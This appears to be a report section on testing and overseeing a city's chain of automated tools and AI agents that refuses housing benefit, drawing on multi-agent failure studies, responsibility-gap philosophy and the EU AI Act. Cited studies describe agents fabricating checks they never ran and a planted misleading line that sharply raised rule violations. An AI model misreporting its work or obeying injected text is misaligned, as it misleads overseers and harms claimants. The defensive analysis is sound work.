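| Group A, first half | 0% | 0% |
| Group A, second half | 50% | 75% |
| **Group A overall** | **25%** | **37.5%** |
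| **Group B, everyone** | **25%** | **43.75%** |

An auditor who tested either tool alone would find that it flags 25 per cent of each group. But the groups' refusal rates differ by more than six percentage points.

The table reverses an example from Dwork and Ilvento, in which people need only one acceptance from two attempts, and two groups' equal acceptance rates of 75 per cent become 87.5 and 93.75 per cent. They regard that result as partly a technicality, because a second chance brings individuals' prospects closer together. A second ground for refusal moves those prospects further apart. In group A, the gap between the two halves grows from 50 points to 75.

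Systems can also interfere with each other by competing for the same person. Dwork and Ilvento's main example is an advertising slot that can show either a job advertisement or one for household goods. Suppose two people are equally qualified, and the job advertiser bids for each half the time. The household-goods advertiser always wins when it bids, and it bids for the first person 80 per cent of the time and for the second 20 per cent. The first person then sees the job advertisement 10 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, although the job advertiser treats them identically. Something similar could happen in a benefits office if files with a high fraud score went to an investigation team and so skipped the ordinary check of the income figure.

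Components that look unfair alone can also combine into a fair system. The city therefore has to compare final refusal rates between groups as well as test each tool. Even this comparison can miss unfairness to a subgroup. Dwork and Ilvento describe a job advertiser that raises its bids for women until the overall numbers for women and men match. Mothers still rarely see the advertisement because household-goods companies outbid the job advertiser for their attention.

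### Why systems of agents fail

Arithmetic can't predict which failures occur, so researchers have studied the records of failed runs. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six experts developed a list of 14 kinds of failure from the records of 150 runs. The experts' agreement reached 0.88 on the kappa scale, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The researchers then applied the list to 1,642 runs of seven popular systems.

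About 44 per cent of the recorded failures came from the design of the system, such as agents that ignored the task's requirements or repeated steps. About 32 per cent came from miscoordination between agents, such as drifting away from the task or failing to ask for missing information. The remaining 24 per cent were failures to verify the result properly. Redesigning a system raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points in one trial and 15.6 in another, so better models are not the only way to reduce failures.

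These are shares of failures in research systems, many of which wrote software or answered test questions, so a benefits office shouldn't expect the same proportions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a practitioner can't tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 failures to expect, so someone has to run the system to find out.

The list also classifies failures by how they look at the end, but the original error can occur much earlier. In November 2026, Wang, Wen and colleagues, in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that led to the failure. The median error occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run. In the larger of their two collections, the error typically preceded its visible result by two-thirds of the run. About 42 per cent of the errors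 were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information, and 26 per cent were fabrications, such as reporting a check the agent had never made.

In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the system changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind it. The housing refusal follows the same pattern, since the payslip was in the file all along.

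A language model did the classifying in this study, and the researchers had no second set of human classifications to compare it with. In 59 per cent of the runs that people had labelled, the model placed the start of the error within one step of the human label, although the two labels measure slightly different things. The researchers also estimated what share of the errors each control could have reached. The highest figures were 74 per cent for an independent judge that reads the unused evidence and 67 per cent for a fixed statement of the task. These are informed guesses, because nobody reran the systems with the controls in place.

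### Trials of the assembled system

The most direct test is to run complete cases through the whole chain. The city could take a random sample of 500 old claims, both approved and refused, and ask experienced staff to decide each one afresh from the original documents, without seeing the automated outputs. It would then run the same claims through the current versions of every component and compare the results. If about 6 per cent of the decisions are wrong, a sample of this size would estimate that rate to within roughly two percentage points. The city would need a separate test to find out whether caseworkers would catch those errors before signing.

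A trial like this catches errors that arise only when the parts work together, and it measures the error rate for refusals, which no supplier provides. With enough claims from each group, it also shows whether refusal rates differ between groups. It is poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one claim in 1,000, a sample of 500 has only about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one example. Staff should therefore add difficult cases, such as incomes close to the limit, handwritten payslips and claimants with two jobs, and report those results separately.

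A trial that compares only final decisions can also miss errors. Suppose the document reader misreads an income of 1,090 as 1,900 for a claimant whose fraud score is high. The rule would have proposed refusal anyway, so the trial would count the decision as correct. In one part of an experiment in *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), every run with a deliberate fault still completed its task, but in 97.2 per cent of those runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence. Testers should check the extracted income and the reasons in the draft as well as the final decision.

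The trial must also include the ordinary software that connects the components. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Tests of the individual agents would not have revealed this.

### Faults injected at handoffs

Waiting for a rare fault to appear is slow, so engineers cause faults deliberately and watch what happens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deciding beforehand how the system should respond to each one. For the housing chain, such a plan might look like this:

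| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The fraud score arrives an hour late | Wait, or pass the claim to a caseworker without assuming any score |
| The income field is empty | Reject the message before the rule runs |
| The income reads 1,900 instead of 1,090 | Find the mismatch with the payslip before anyone signs |
| The score belongs to another claimant | Stop because the claim numbers differ |
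| The draft finding lacks its last paragraph | Block the signature |

Testers can automate much of this. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that delays, drops or shortens messages at chosen handoffs and marks each fault in the trace, so nobody later mistakes a staged fault for a real one.

Zhou and colleagues used this method in more than 29,000 runs of small agent teams, on tasks including website administration, software repair and office work. About 80 per cent of the injected faults ended in failure. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7 per cent gave no warning when the fault occurred. That share rose to 76.2 per cent when a message arrived incomplete. When the message carrying the evidence never arrived, there were no silent failures, because the next agent had nothing to work with and the run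 visibly stalled. Testers who only disconnect components will therefore miss the more dangerous faults.

The experiment also compared ways of connecting the agents. Teams arranged in a single line succeeded in 3.3 per cent of the runs with faults. When the researchers added a direct route from the agent that gathered the evidence to the final decision, success rose to 53.0 per cent. Changing the language model turned at most 4.5 per cent of failures into successes. The extra route helped only if the fault occurred after the two routes separated, since otherwise both carried the same damaged information. In the housing chain, a useful second route would have to start from the payslip, because all the existing routes begin after the misreading.

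Checking the evidence and fetching it again has a similar limit. In a smaller test of teams arranged in a single line, Zhou and colleagues combined this kind of protection with resending lost messages. The combination rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none when it also affected the repeat deliveries.

Fault injection can test only the faults someone thinks of. It shows how the chain responds to a misread income, but not how often the document reader misreads one. Most of the errors in Wang, Wen and colleagues' study began as decisions or fabrications inside an agent, so testers should replace an agent's output with a plausible false statement as well as damaging messages in transit.

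### Structured handoffs

Structured handoffs also help because, without set fields, agents usually pass on summaries, which lose some kinds of information sooner than others. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied 36 scenarios in which information came with a condition on its use, such as "for the scheduler only". On a scale where 1 means that every condition is kept word for word, free-text summaries scored about 0.80. When summaries were limited to 25 words, the score fell to about 0.57, though nearly all the facts were kept. In the housing case, "1,900, blurred scan, check against payslip" could easily reach the caseworker as "income: 1,900".

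A fixed field for the condition helped a great deal when it was correct. None of 48 outputs leaked private information when each item carried a list of the people allowed to see it, but 44 of 48 did when the researchers filled the list with wrong entries. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes how instructions to stop work weaken as they pass between agents. An instruction to stop can become a caveat in a shorter message, or look like a minor change of plan if a deadline comes first. Some of this weakening occurred even when the shorter message kept all its fields.

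Fixed fields also let ordinary code check the result. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an orchestrator quote each of the user's requirements exactly and add a condition that a program could test. The program signed the list to make any later change detectable, and compared the final decision with it. The program caught 78.7 per cent of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model checking the same runs caught 59.0 per cent.

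The remaining failures came from the first step, when the orchestrator drew up the list. These failures disappeared when the researchers supplied a perfect list. When an attacker slipped one misleading line into the material before signing, violations rose from 14.6 to 37.5 per cent with one model and from 16.7 to 97.2 per cent with another. Stricter checks on the list blocked all of these attacks but also rejected 11 to 46 per cent of legitimate requests, depending on the model.

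Chen and colleagues' result applies to the document reader. A signature on its output would prove that the figure of 1,900 reached the caseworker unaltered, but the figure would still be wrong. The city should add fields for the reader's confidence and for the place on the payslip where it found the number. The rule could then hold back any claim with a low-confidence income, although a confident misreading would still get through. A checker could use the location to go straight to the source.

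### Failures that appear only after many rounds

All these tests can miss failures that build up slowly. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent. It may correct some mistakes, but it may also build on them. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A test that ended after ten turns of waiting might have recorded only that a colleague was slow to reply, and missed the agent's mistake.

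Discussion among agents can also produce errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures that emerge as agents deliberate over several rounds. The paper on coordination as an architectural layer cites research in which pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Testing a single exchange can't reveal either problem.

The drafting agent handles each claim in a few steps, so the city has less reason to worry about long runs unless the agent keeps notes from one claim to the next. If it does, testers should replay a month of claims in their original order, with the same test claim at the start and end. If the two findings differ in substance, something the agent stored in between affected the second. A limit on the number of steps would also stop an agent from waiting or repeating itself indefinitely.

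The slowest failure in the housing chain would come from the fraud-score company training its model on the city's refusals. The city can't rehearse this, because it can't retrain the company's model. The city's weekly rerun of old claims might reveal that scores were drifting, but only after the altered scores had affected real claimants. It is safer to withhold the refusals from the company until staff have checked that they were right.

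## Naming the people who must answer

Suppose the city's trial shows that 6 per cent of its decisions are wrong. Someone has to act on that figure, and someone has to explain the refusals the city has already sent out. Choosing those people is an administrative task, but philosophers have disputed since 2004 whether anyone can fairly answer for what a learning machine does.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

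Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its best-known form. It runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually has that control. The operator answers for the results while the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
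3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. People often can't supervise such a machine either, because it works too fast, has more information than they do, or does a job for which no expert is available.
5. Society will not give these machines up. There will therefore be harms for which nobody had enough control to be fairly responsible.

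One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive's company loses money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but cannot rule out a particular long wait, because the system learns by trial and error.

In Matthias's account, programmers lose control gradually. Someone who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers have to infer its behaviour from tests. If the network keeps learning, the tests go out of date. An autonomous agent may also act where its maker cannot see it, so the maker may hear of a fault only much later.

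Much of this depends on machines that learn while in use. The city's document reader changes only when its supplier updates it, so the city can run it on thousands of old payslips and find that it misreads about one income in a hundred. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about overall performance is no guarantee against errors. This is the weakest point in the argument. Anyone who knew the error rate could have foreseen ten misread incomes a day and arranged a check, even though nobody could have foreseen that this claimant's 1,090 euros would become 1,900. In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but sets this aside as a different point, although it is the main point for the housing claimant.

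*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, reasoning that it is hard to blame any one individual because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an agent. But few people have complete control over anything they answer for, and several people may share the blame even when it is hard to blame any one of them. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, think the word "autonomous" causes some of the trouble. Engineers use it for a system that runs without step-by-step instructions, while moral philosophers use it for a being that can adopt its own principles. Attributing a failure to a system's "autonomy" draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and decided to deploy it.

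### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four forms of responsibility, each of which can go missing separately:

| Gap | What is missing | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame, given what that person intended, knew and controlled | Nobody knew that the income was wrong |
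| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The caseworker cannot tell the claimant where 1,900 came from |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its actions to a forum | The city cannot tell a court how the fraud-score company calculates a score |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and are able and willing to do it | Nobody regards comparing the income with the payslip as their task |

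A department that ran entirely on fixed rules, with no machine learning, could still have all four gaps. When a public body automates its decisions, discretion passes from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whose work citizens rarely see. Engineers may believe that their product benefits the public and that its side effects are someone else's concern.

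Closing one gap can leave another open, as when a company compensates a claimant without explaining anything. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a rich company may just absorb the cost of compensation, and that liability law does not cover risky conduct that causes no provable harm. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of what AI agents do, to address the gaps in culpability and public accountability by supplying the evidence that both require. But even perfect records would not lead anyone in the benefits office to see the payslip as their responsibility. An employer can do more about active responsibility by giving someone the task of checking it. If the city had done so, a member of staff might have caught the misreading before there was anything to explain or anyone to blame.

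### Whether a gap would do any harm

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but doubts that they matter. He imagines an engineer who single-handedly designs, builds and operates a self-driving vehicle. The engineer cannot predict how it will behave but sends it out without trying to identify or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer is plainly to blame, even though the vehicle was unpredictable. Königs concludes that a machine's autonomy never excuses carelessness or malice, so a gap can arise only when everyone involved has taken due care.

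If that is right, it answers a common worry, shared by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, that people who can legitimately avoid blame will have less reason to prevent harm. Careless people would still face blame, claims for compensation and punishment. Königs also challenges those who believe in the gap to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but not with an autonomous one, and he thinks nobody has done so clearly.

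Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that need not trouble anyone makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is largely about the word "gap", and Königs could restate his position without it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further and argues that the concept is defective and that two more precise concepts should replace it, one about knowledge and the other about control.

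Königs has a harder time saying what due care requires. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already raised this difficulty against the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compared AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. But bridge-builders have settled standards of care, and it is disputed whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI.

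Königs also gave his engineer sole charge of the vehicle to set aside the problem of many hands, although he expects some of his findings to carry over. That simplification leaves out the main difficulty in the housing case. The supplier, the IT team, the head of benefits and the caseworker may each have taken due care over their own part, but nobody had the job of comparing the income with the payslip. If the chain grew one purchase at a time, it may also be hard to identify who should have assigned that job. Königs's reply therefore works much better once an organisation has said in advance who must take care of what.

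### Making the whole network responsible

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, assigns responsibility for harms that result from actions that are neutral in themselves, without looking for a careless person. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and the two together cause a harm, Alice and Bob may not have meant to cause it. Neither would then be responsible under an ethics concerned only with intentions. Floridi starts instead from whether those affected are worse off. If they are, every causally relevant agent in the network is fully responsible by default, whatever it intended, though there can be grounds for overriding this default. The model draws partly on strict liability and partly on back propagation, the method of training a neural network by passing the error backwards through all its layers.

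On this view, the document reader's supplier, the IT team, the head of benefits and the caseworker would each start out fully responsible for the refusal. The fraud-score company would not be responsible if the claimant's score was low, because the rule proposed refusal on income alone. All of them would have a reason to look beyond their own component, and no one could defend themselves just by blaming the others.

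Floridi contrasts this approach with an ethics built around individual punishment and reward. The approach is much more convincing as a rule about repair than as a rule about blame. It seems fair to ask everyone who contributed to a wrongful refusal to help put it right and prevent the next one, but unfair to tell the caseworker that they are as guilty as the people who never arranged a check. Thompson's objection to separating accountability from responsibility applies here too, since people who must answer for everything have little reason to be careful about anything in particular. The claimant also gains less than it appears, because there is still no single person to telephone when four parties are fully responsible.

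### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer to design systems so that responsibility gaps are less likely to arise. They build on an account of meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. People can have this kind of control without operating a machine directly. It depends on two conditions, which apply to the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines.

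Tracking requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the facts of the situation. The city's reason for refusing a claim is that the claimant earns more than the limit. Its chain failed the tracking condition because it responded to a number on a screen that was unrelated to the claimant's earnings. Comparing the number with the payslip would restore the connection. The software need not do this itself, because the people in the arrangement can.

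Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use understands what the system can and cannot do. The same person must also recognise that others may legitimately hold them to account for its behaviour, and be capable of living up to that role. In the benefits office, the IT team knows how the document reader fails but sees refusals as the benefits department's responsibility. The caseworkers know they are responsible for refusals but have never seen the reader's error rate. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the city fails this condition as well.

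The account is a good guide to design but less helpful after a failure, because it leaves open who is to blame when nobody met the conditions. The tracking condition also depends heavily on which aims count as "relevant". The finance department wants fewer payments, the claimant wants the benefit the law provides, and a system could track one of these aims while ignoring the other. Applying the condition therefore requires an argument for which aim should count.

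### The moral crumple zone

An arrangement that fails the tracing condition can leave nobody to blame or put the blame on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, named the second outcome in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

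This can happen even when the person is partly at fault, as in a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator looking at a phone instead of the road. But it also found that Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their tendency to become complacent, all because of an inadequate safety culture. The software made no provision for pedestrians who were not at a crossing. The board also criticised Arizona's oversight of such tests.

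In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, who in 2023 pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it is too simplistic to treat the operator as the one in control. Uber had chosen to test features on a public road before they were safe, and Arizona had opened its roads to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the company and the state both bear some moral culpability on the face of it, and owe an explanation to the victim's relatives and the public. The operator was also at fault for looking at a phone, but was the only one of the three to receive a criminal penalty.

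The city's caseworkers could take the blame in the same way, because their signatures are on the refusals. Medsker and Virmani describe a wider group at risk, including data annotators, content moderators and junior operators on short contracts. Their corrections often make a supposedly autonomous system reliable, but their work mostly goes unnoticed until something goes wrong.

### A theorem about unassigned responsibility

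Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to settle part of the dispute with mathematics. They prove that in certain groups of people and AI agents, no division of responsibility among individual members can satisfy four conditions at once:

- Attributability: only members who had a causal effect on the outcome receive a share.
- Foreseeability bound: no member's share is larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given what they knew and did.
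- Non-vacuity: at least one share is large enough to matter.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if people and AI agents form a loop, in which each member's output eventually affects that member again. Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest loop that contains at least one person and one AI agent. Let *a* be the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in any such loop. Autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

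The proof is short. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so under attributability nobody else can receive a share. To predict such an outcome, each member has to predict the independent part of another member's behaviour, and this limits everyone's foresight to at most 1 − *a*. The foreseeability bound applies the same limit to each share. All the shares together can therefore come to no more than *n*(1 − *a*), and completeness is impossible if this is less than 1, which happens when:

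*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, no share can exceed 0.3, so the three shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the accountability horizon, which is unrelated to the supply-chain term of the same name.

Suppose the three members could have predicted a harm with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The foreseeability bound limits each member's share to that member's probability, so the shares can total only 0.7. Completeness requires assigning the remaining 0.3 as well, which would make at least one member answer for more than they could foresee.

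The same example also shows a weakness in the result. If one member's foresight reaches 0.4, then *a* cannot be above 0.6, which is under the threshold for a loop of three. Tibebu and Shemtaga state that a complete division always exists below the threshold, but their argument assumes that the members' limits add up to at least 1, which is not true here. A group above the threshold cannot satisfy all four conditions, but a group below it may also fail to satisfy them.

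### How much the theorem rests on its assumptions

The model leaves out the people who matter most in practice. It treats the design of the loop as fixed, so a manager who bought the agents, set their permissions and could have switched them off counts as having no causal effect on the outcomes. Attributability then rules out giving that manager any share of the responsibility, even though an inquiry into a real failure would probably start with the manager.

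The threshold also requires that more than two-thirds of an agent's actions fall outside what its supervisor would approve, because *a* can exceed 0.67 only if both of the numbers that make it up do. In the paper's example of automated trading, the average for the agents is 92 per cent. An organisation that lets such agents trade takes a risk it could easily foresee, even if it could not foresee any particular loss. On Königs's view, the people who approved this may well have been careless, and their carelessness would close the gap.

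AI agents can also receive shares, so a division that counts as complete may be of little use to someone with a grievance. With one person and two AI agents in a loop, and *a* at 0.6, the person's share cannot exceed 0.4. At least 0.6 must go to the agents, which cannot pay compensation or explain themselves to a court in the usual way. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests developing ways to hold accountable either the AI itself or an associated party, such as its owner. Holding the owner accountable is far simpler where one exists, as in the city's case.

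Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their result on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that this confirms only that the model is internally consistent, not that it describes real systems, whose autonomy nobody has measured in this way. Their claim that audits and transparency cannot remove the impossibility holds only if autonomy stays the same, but in their model greater transparency reduces autonomy by making the agent's beliefs easier to predict.

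Even someone who accepts the model can reject the conditions. Limiting a person's share of responsibility to the probability of the harm gives strange results. If someone points a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at another person and pulls the trigger, the shooter can foresee only a one-in-six chance of a death, yet few people would call the shooter one-sixth responsible for it. Completeness is also doubtful because it treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, so a larger share for one person means less for everyone else. Floridi's proposal makes every contributor fully responsible, and people often judge two people who commit a crime together the same way.

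Tibebu and Shemtaga examine some of these alternatives. If the shares had to cover only 70 per cent of the responsibility, limits of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 would be just enough. The impossibility would disappear if it were enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Strict liability removes the foreseeability bound, since a court can order a party to pay for harm it could not have predicted. The theorem therefore identifies a real conflict between two demands: that every harm should be fully accounted for, and that nobody should answer for more than they could foresee. An organisation that makes both demands may have to give one up, but the theorem does not show that no one can be answerable for the work of AI agents.

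The theorem does not apply to the housing refusal, because information passes only one way, from the payslip to the signature. It could become relevant if caseworkers could send a draft back for the agent to revise, which would create a loop of two with a threshold of 0.5. To reach that threshold, the drafting agent would have to act, more than half the time, in ways the caseworker would not approve. Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend avoiding small loops by not letting agents adapt to their reviewers during the same decision, and the city can easily follow that advice.

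### An owner for each part and one for the whole

The city can therefore appoint people to answer for its decisions without waiting for philosophers to agree. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether a person can take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by declaring it. Whether or not they can, an employer can give someone the task of preventing a kind of harm and explaining it if it occurs. This forward-looking responsibility requires only that the person accepts the task and has the means to carry it out.

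Each component needs a named owner, and so does the decision as a whole. In the housing case, the list might look like this:

| What the owner answers for | Owner | A power that the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | An IT engineer | To suspend the reader and have staff enter incomes by hand |
| Fraud score | The manager of the fraud-score contract | To get individual scores explained, and to have the rule run without a score |
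| Drafting agent and its language model | A second IT engineer | To restrict the agent's tools or withdraw it |
| Refusal rule | The head of benefits | To change the rule |
| Caseworkers' review | The caseworkers' team manager | To reduce the number of files per caseworker |
| The decision as a whole | The deputy chief executive | To overrule the other owners and stop all refusals |

Without the last row, the table could still leave no one to answer for the misread income. The engineer could show that the document reader met its target, and the head of benefits could show that the rule ran correctly. The owner of the whole decision answers for the handoffs, the share of refusals that are wrong and the explanation the city gives a court. That person has to be senior enough to instruct both the IT team and the benefits department, which rules out the head of benefits as well as the caseworkers.

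An owner also needs information. The document reader's owner should see its error rate on real payslips and the supplier's notices of new versions. The owner of the whole decision could read ten signed refusals a week alongside the original documents. A busy official could manage that many, and would see directly what the chain does to people. If 6 per cent of refusals are wrong, there is about a 54 per cent chance that a week's ten files will contain no errors, but about a 92 per cent chance that the 40 files read over four weeks will contain at least one.

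It is easier to promise component owners authority and resources than to provide them. The engineer's power to suspend the document reader is of little use unless staff are available to type in 1,000 incomes a day or the city accepts a delay. The contract manager needs legal help to enforce the terms on explaining scores. All component owners need working time set aside for the role, since most already have other jobs.

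The city can't appoint anyone inside the fraud-score company, but it can require the company to name a person who will answer its questions. For some risks, there may be no one to name. Reid and colleagues examine risks in systems of several AI agents, identify who is in a position to act on each one, and find that some fall to no existing actor. The city should record such a risk on its list as having no owner and name the person who decided to go ahead regardless, who then answers for the decision to accept it.

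### Roles in the European code and Singapore's framework

Owners can fail too, so other people have to watch them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models offers a useful division of labour. It is a voluntary code, and this part of it concerns companies whose models are powerful enough to pose systemic risks, meaning harms on a large scale across society. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, explains that these companies must assign four responsibilities:

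| Role | What it involves | A possible equivalent in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Overseeing how the organisation assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the city council |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks and responding when something goes wrong | The owners of the components and of the whole decision |
| Risk support and monitoring | Helping the owners and keeping watch on their work | A small team that runs the tests and tracks error rates |
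| Risk assurance | Checking independently whether the arrangements are adequate | Internal auditors or an outside firm |

Comparing a benefits office to a developer of frontier models is only an analogy, but it is helpful because organisations often appoint an owner and do nothing more. If the engineer who owns the document reader also designs its tests and reports the results, a council committee will hear only what the engineer has noticed and chosen to pass on. A small city could let one team support several owners, but the people who provide assurance should not check their own work.

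The code also requires companies to give the people in these roles appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, under management's oversight. It asks for a healthy risk culture, in which those people approach risk in a reasoned and balanced way. DG CNECT considers the allocation of the four roles the part most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for it.

Singapore's government published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026, which Tibebu and Shemtaga describe as the first governance framework devoted to AI agents. By their account, it makes four recommendations: limit the risks through design, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable the system's users to take responsibility. The city could apply the first by preventing the drafting agent from changing any benefit record, and the last by telling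 caseworkers how often the document reader is wrong, so that they know when to open the payslip.

The two documents complement each other. The European code divides the work of managing risk within an organisation, while Singapore's framework also covers the design of the agent and the people who use it. Tibebu and Shemtaga object that frameworks of this kind assume meaningful human accountability is achievable but offer no test for when it is. The objection is partly persuasive for agents that act largely on their own in close loops with people, but much less so for the city, whose chain contains no such loop.

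### Signs that an owner exists only on paper

An organisation can easily list an owner for each component without changing how it works. The simplest way to check whether the owners are doing the job is to ask each one how often their component is wrong. An owner who has to ask the supplier is not getting regular information, and one who learns of failures from complaints or the press hears about them after everyone else. Nobody is doing the job if the named owner is a committee, a shared mailbox or someone who has left the organisation.

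Authority is harder to judge from the outside. An owner who has never stopped or changed anything may have a component that works very well, or may lack the power to intervene. The city can find out by rehearsing a suspension. On a quiet afternoon, the deputy chief executive asks the engineer to suspend the document reader, and someone times it. If the engineer needs signatures from three managers, those managers hold the power and should share the responsibility. If the document reader stops at once but claims pile up because no one is available to type in the incomes, the engineer has authority without resources.

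An owner can be too junior or too senior. A junior owner who would have to overrule the head of benefits is unlikely to do it, and may have been given the role mainly to take the blame. A chief executive who owns 40 systems has enough authority but probably doesn't look at any of them. The city can also ask the owners of neighbouring components, separately, who checks what passes between them. If the document reader's owner names the head of benefits and the head of benefits names the IT team, the city has found the gap in checking that let the misread income through.

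The most telling evidence is how the organization responds to an owner's requests. Suppose the engineer requests two days of staff time to test a new version of the document reader, and the finance director refuses. The engineer should not have to answer for errors that the test would have caught. If the finance director has to sign the refusal and record a reason, responsibility moves to the finance director. Without that record, the engineer is still officially responsible for a risk that the finance director chose to take.

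## Placing human review where it can change the outcome

The city's caseworkers already review every refusal, and one of them signed the refusal that rested on a misread income. To change a result, a reviewer needs enough time, information from outside the components under review, competence in the subject, and the power to stop or reverse the decision before it takes effect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on the supervision of AI agents, gives a similar list and adds that a person "in the loop" provides no real control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the step that matters.

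The caseworker who signed the refusal mainly lacked independent information, because the screen and the draft finding both repeated the document reader's figure.

A reviewer's power to overturn a decision can also be weaker than it looks. Suppose a caseworker can approve a refusal with one click, but has to fill in a form and telephone the head of benefits to overturn it. The extra work gives the caseworker a reason to let a refusal stand, especially when busy.

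### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out five things that the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

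| What an overseer must be able to do | What this could mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies | Caseworkers know how often the document reader is wrong and which paperwork it misreads |
| Stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking | Managers show caseworkers examples of errors that the team has signed |
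| Interpret the output correctly | The fraud-score company explains what a high score means |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | A caseworker can type in the income from the payslip and rerun the rule |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts safely | The team manager can suspend refusals while claims wait |

The provider must either build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

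Article 14 sets a specific procedure only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases where this requirement is considered disproportionate under the law. A second reviewer adds little protection if both reviewers look at the same misleading screen, just as a second automated checker adds little if its errors are correlated with the first's.

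The article sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. The city could arrange everything in the table and still give its caseworkers two minutes for each file. A court might decide that this was not effective oversight, but the article gives the city no figure to plan by.

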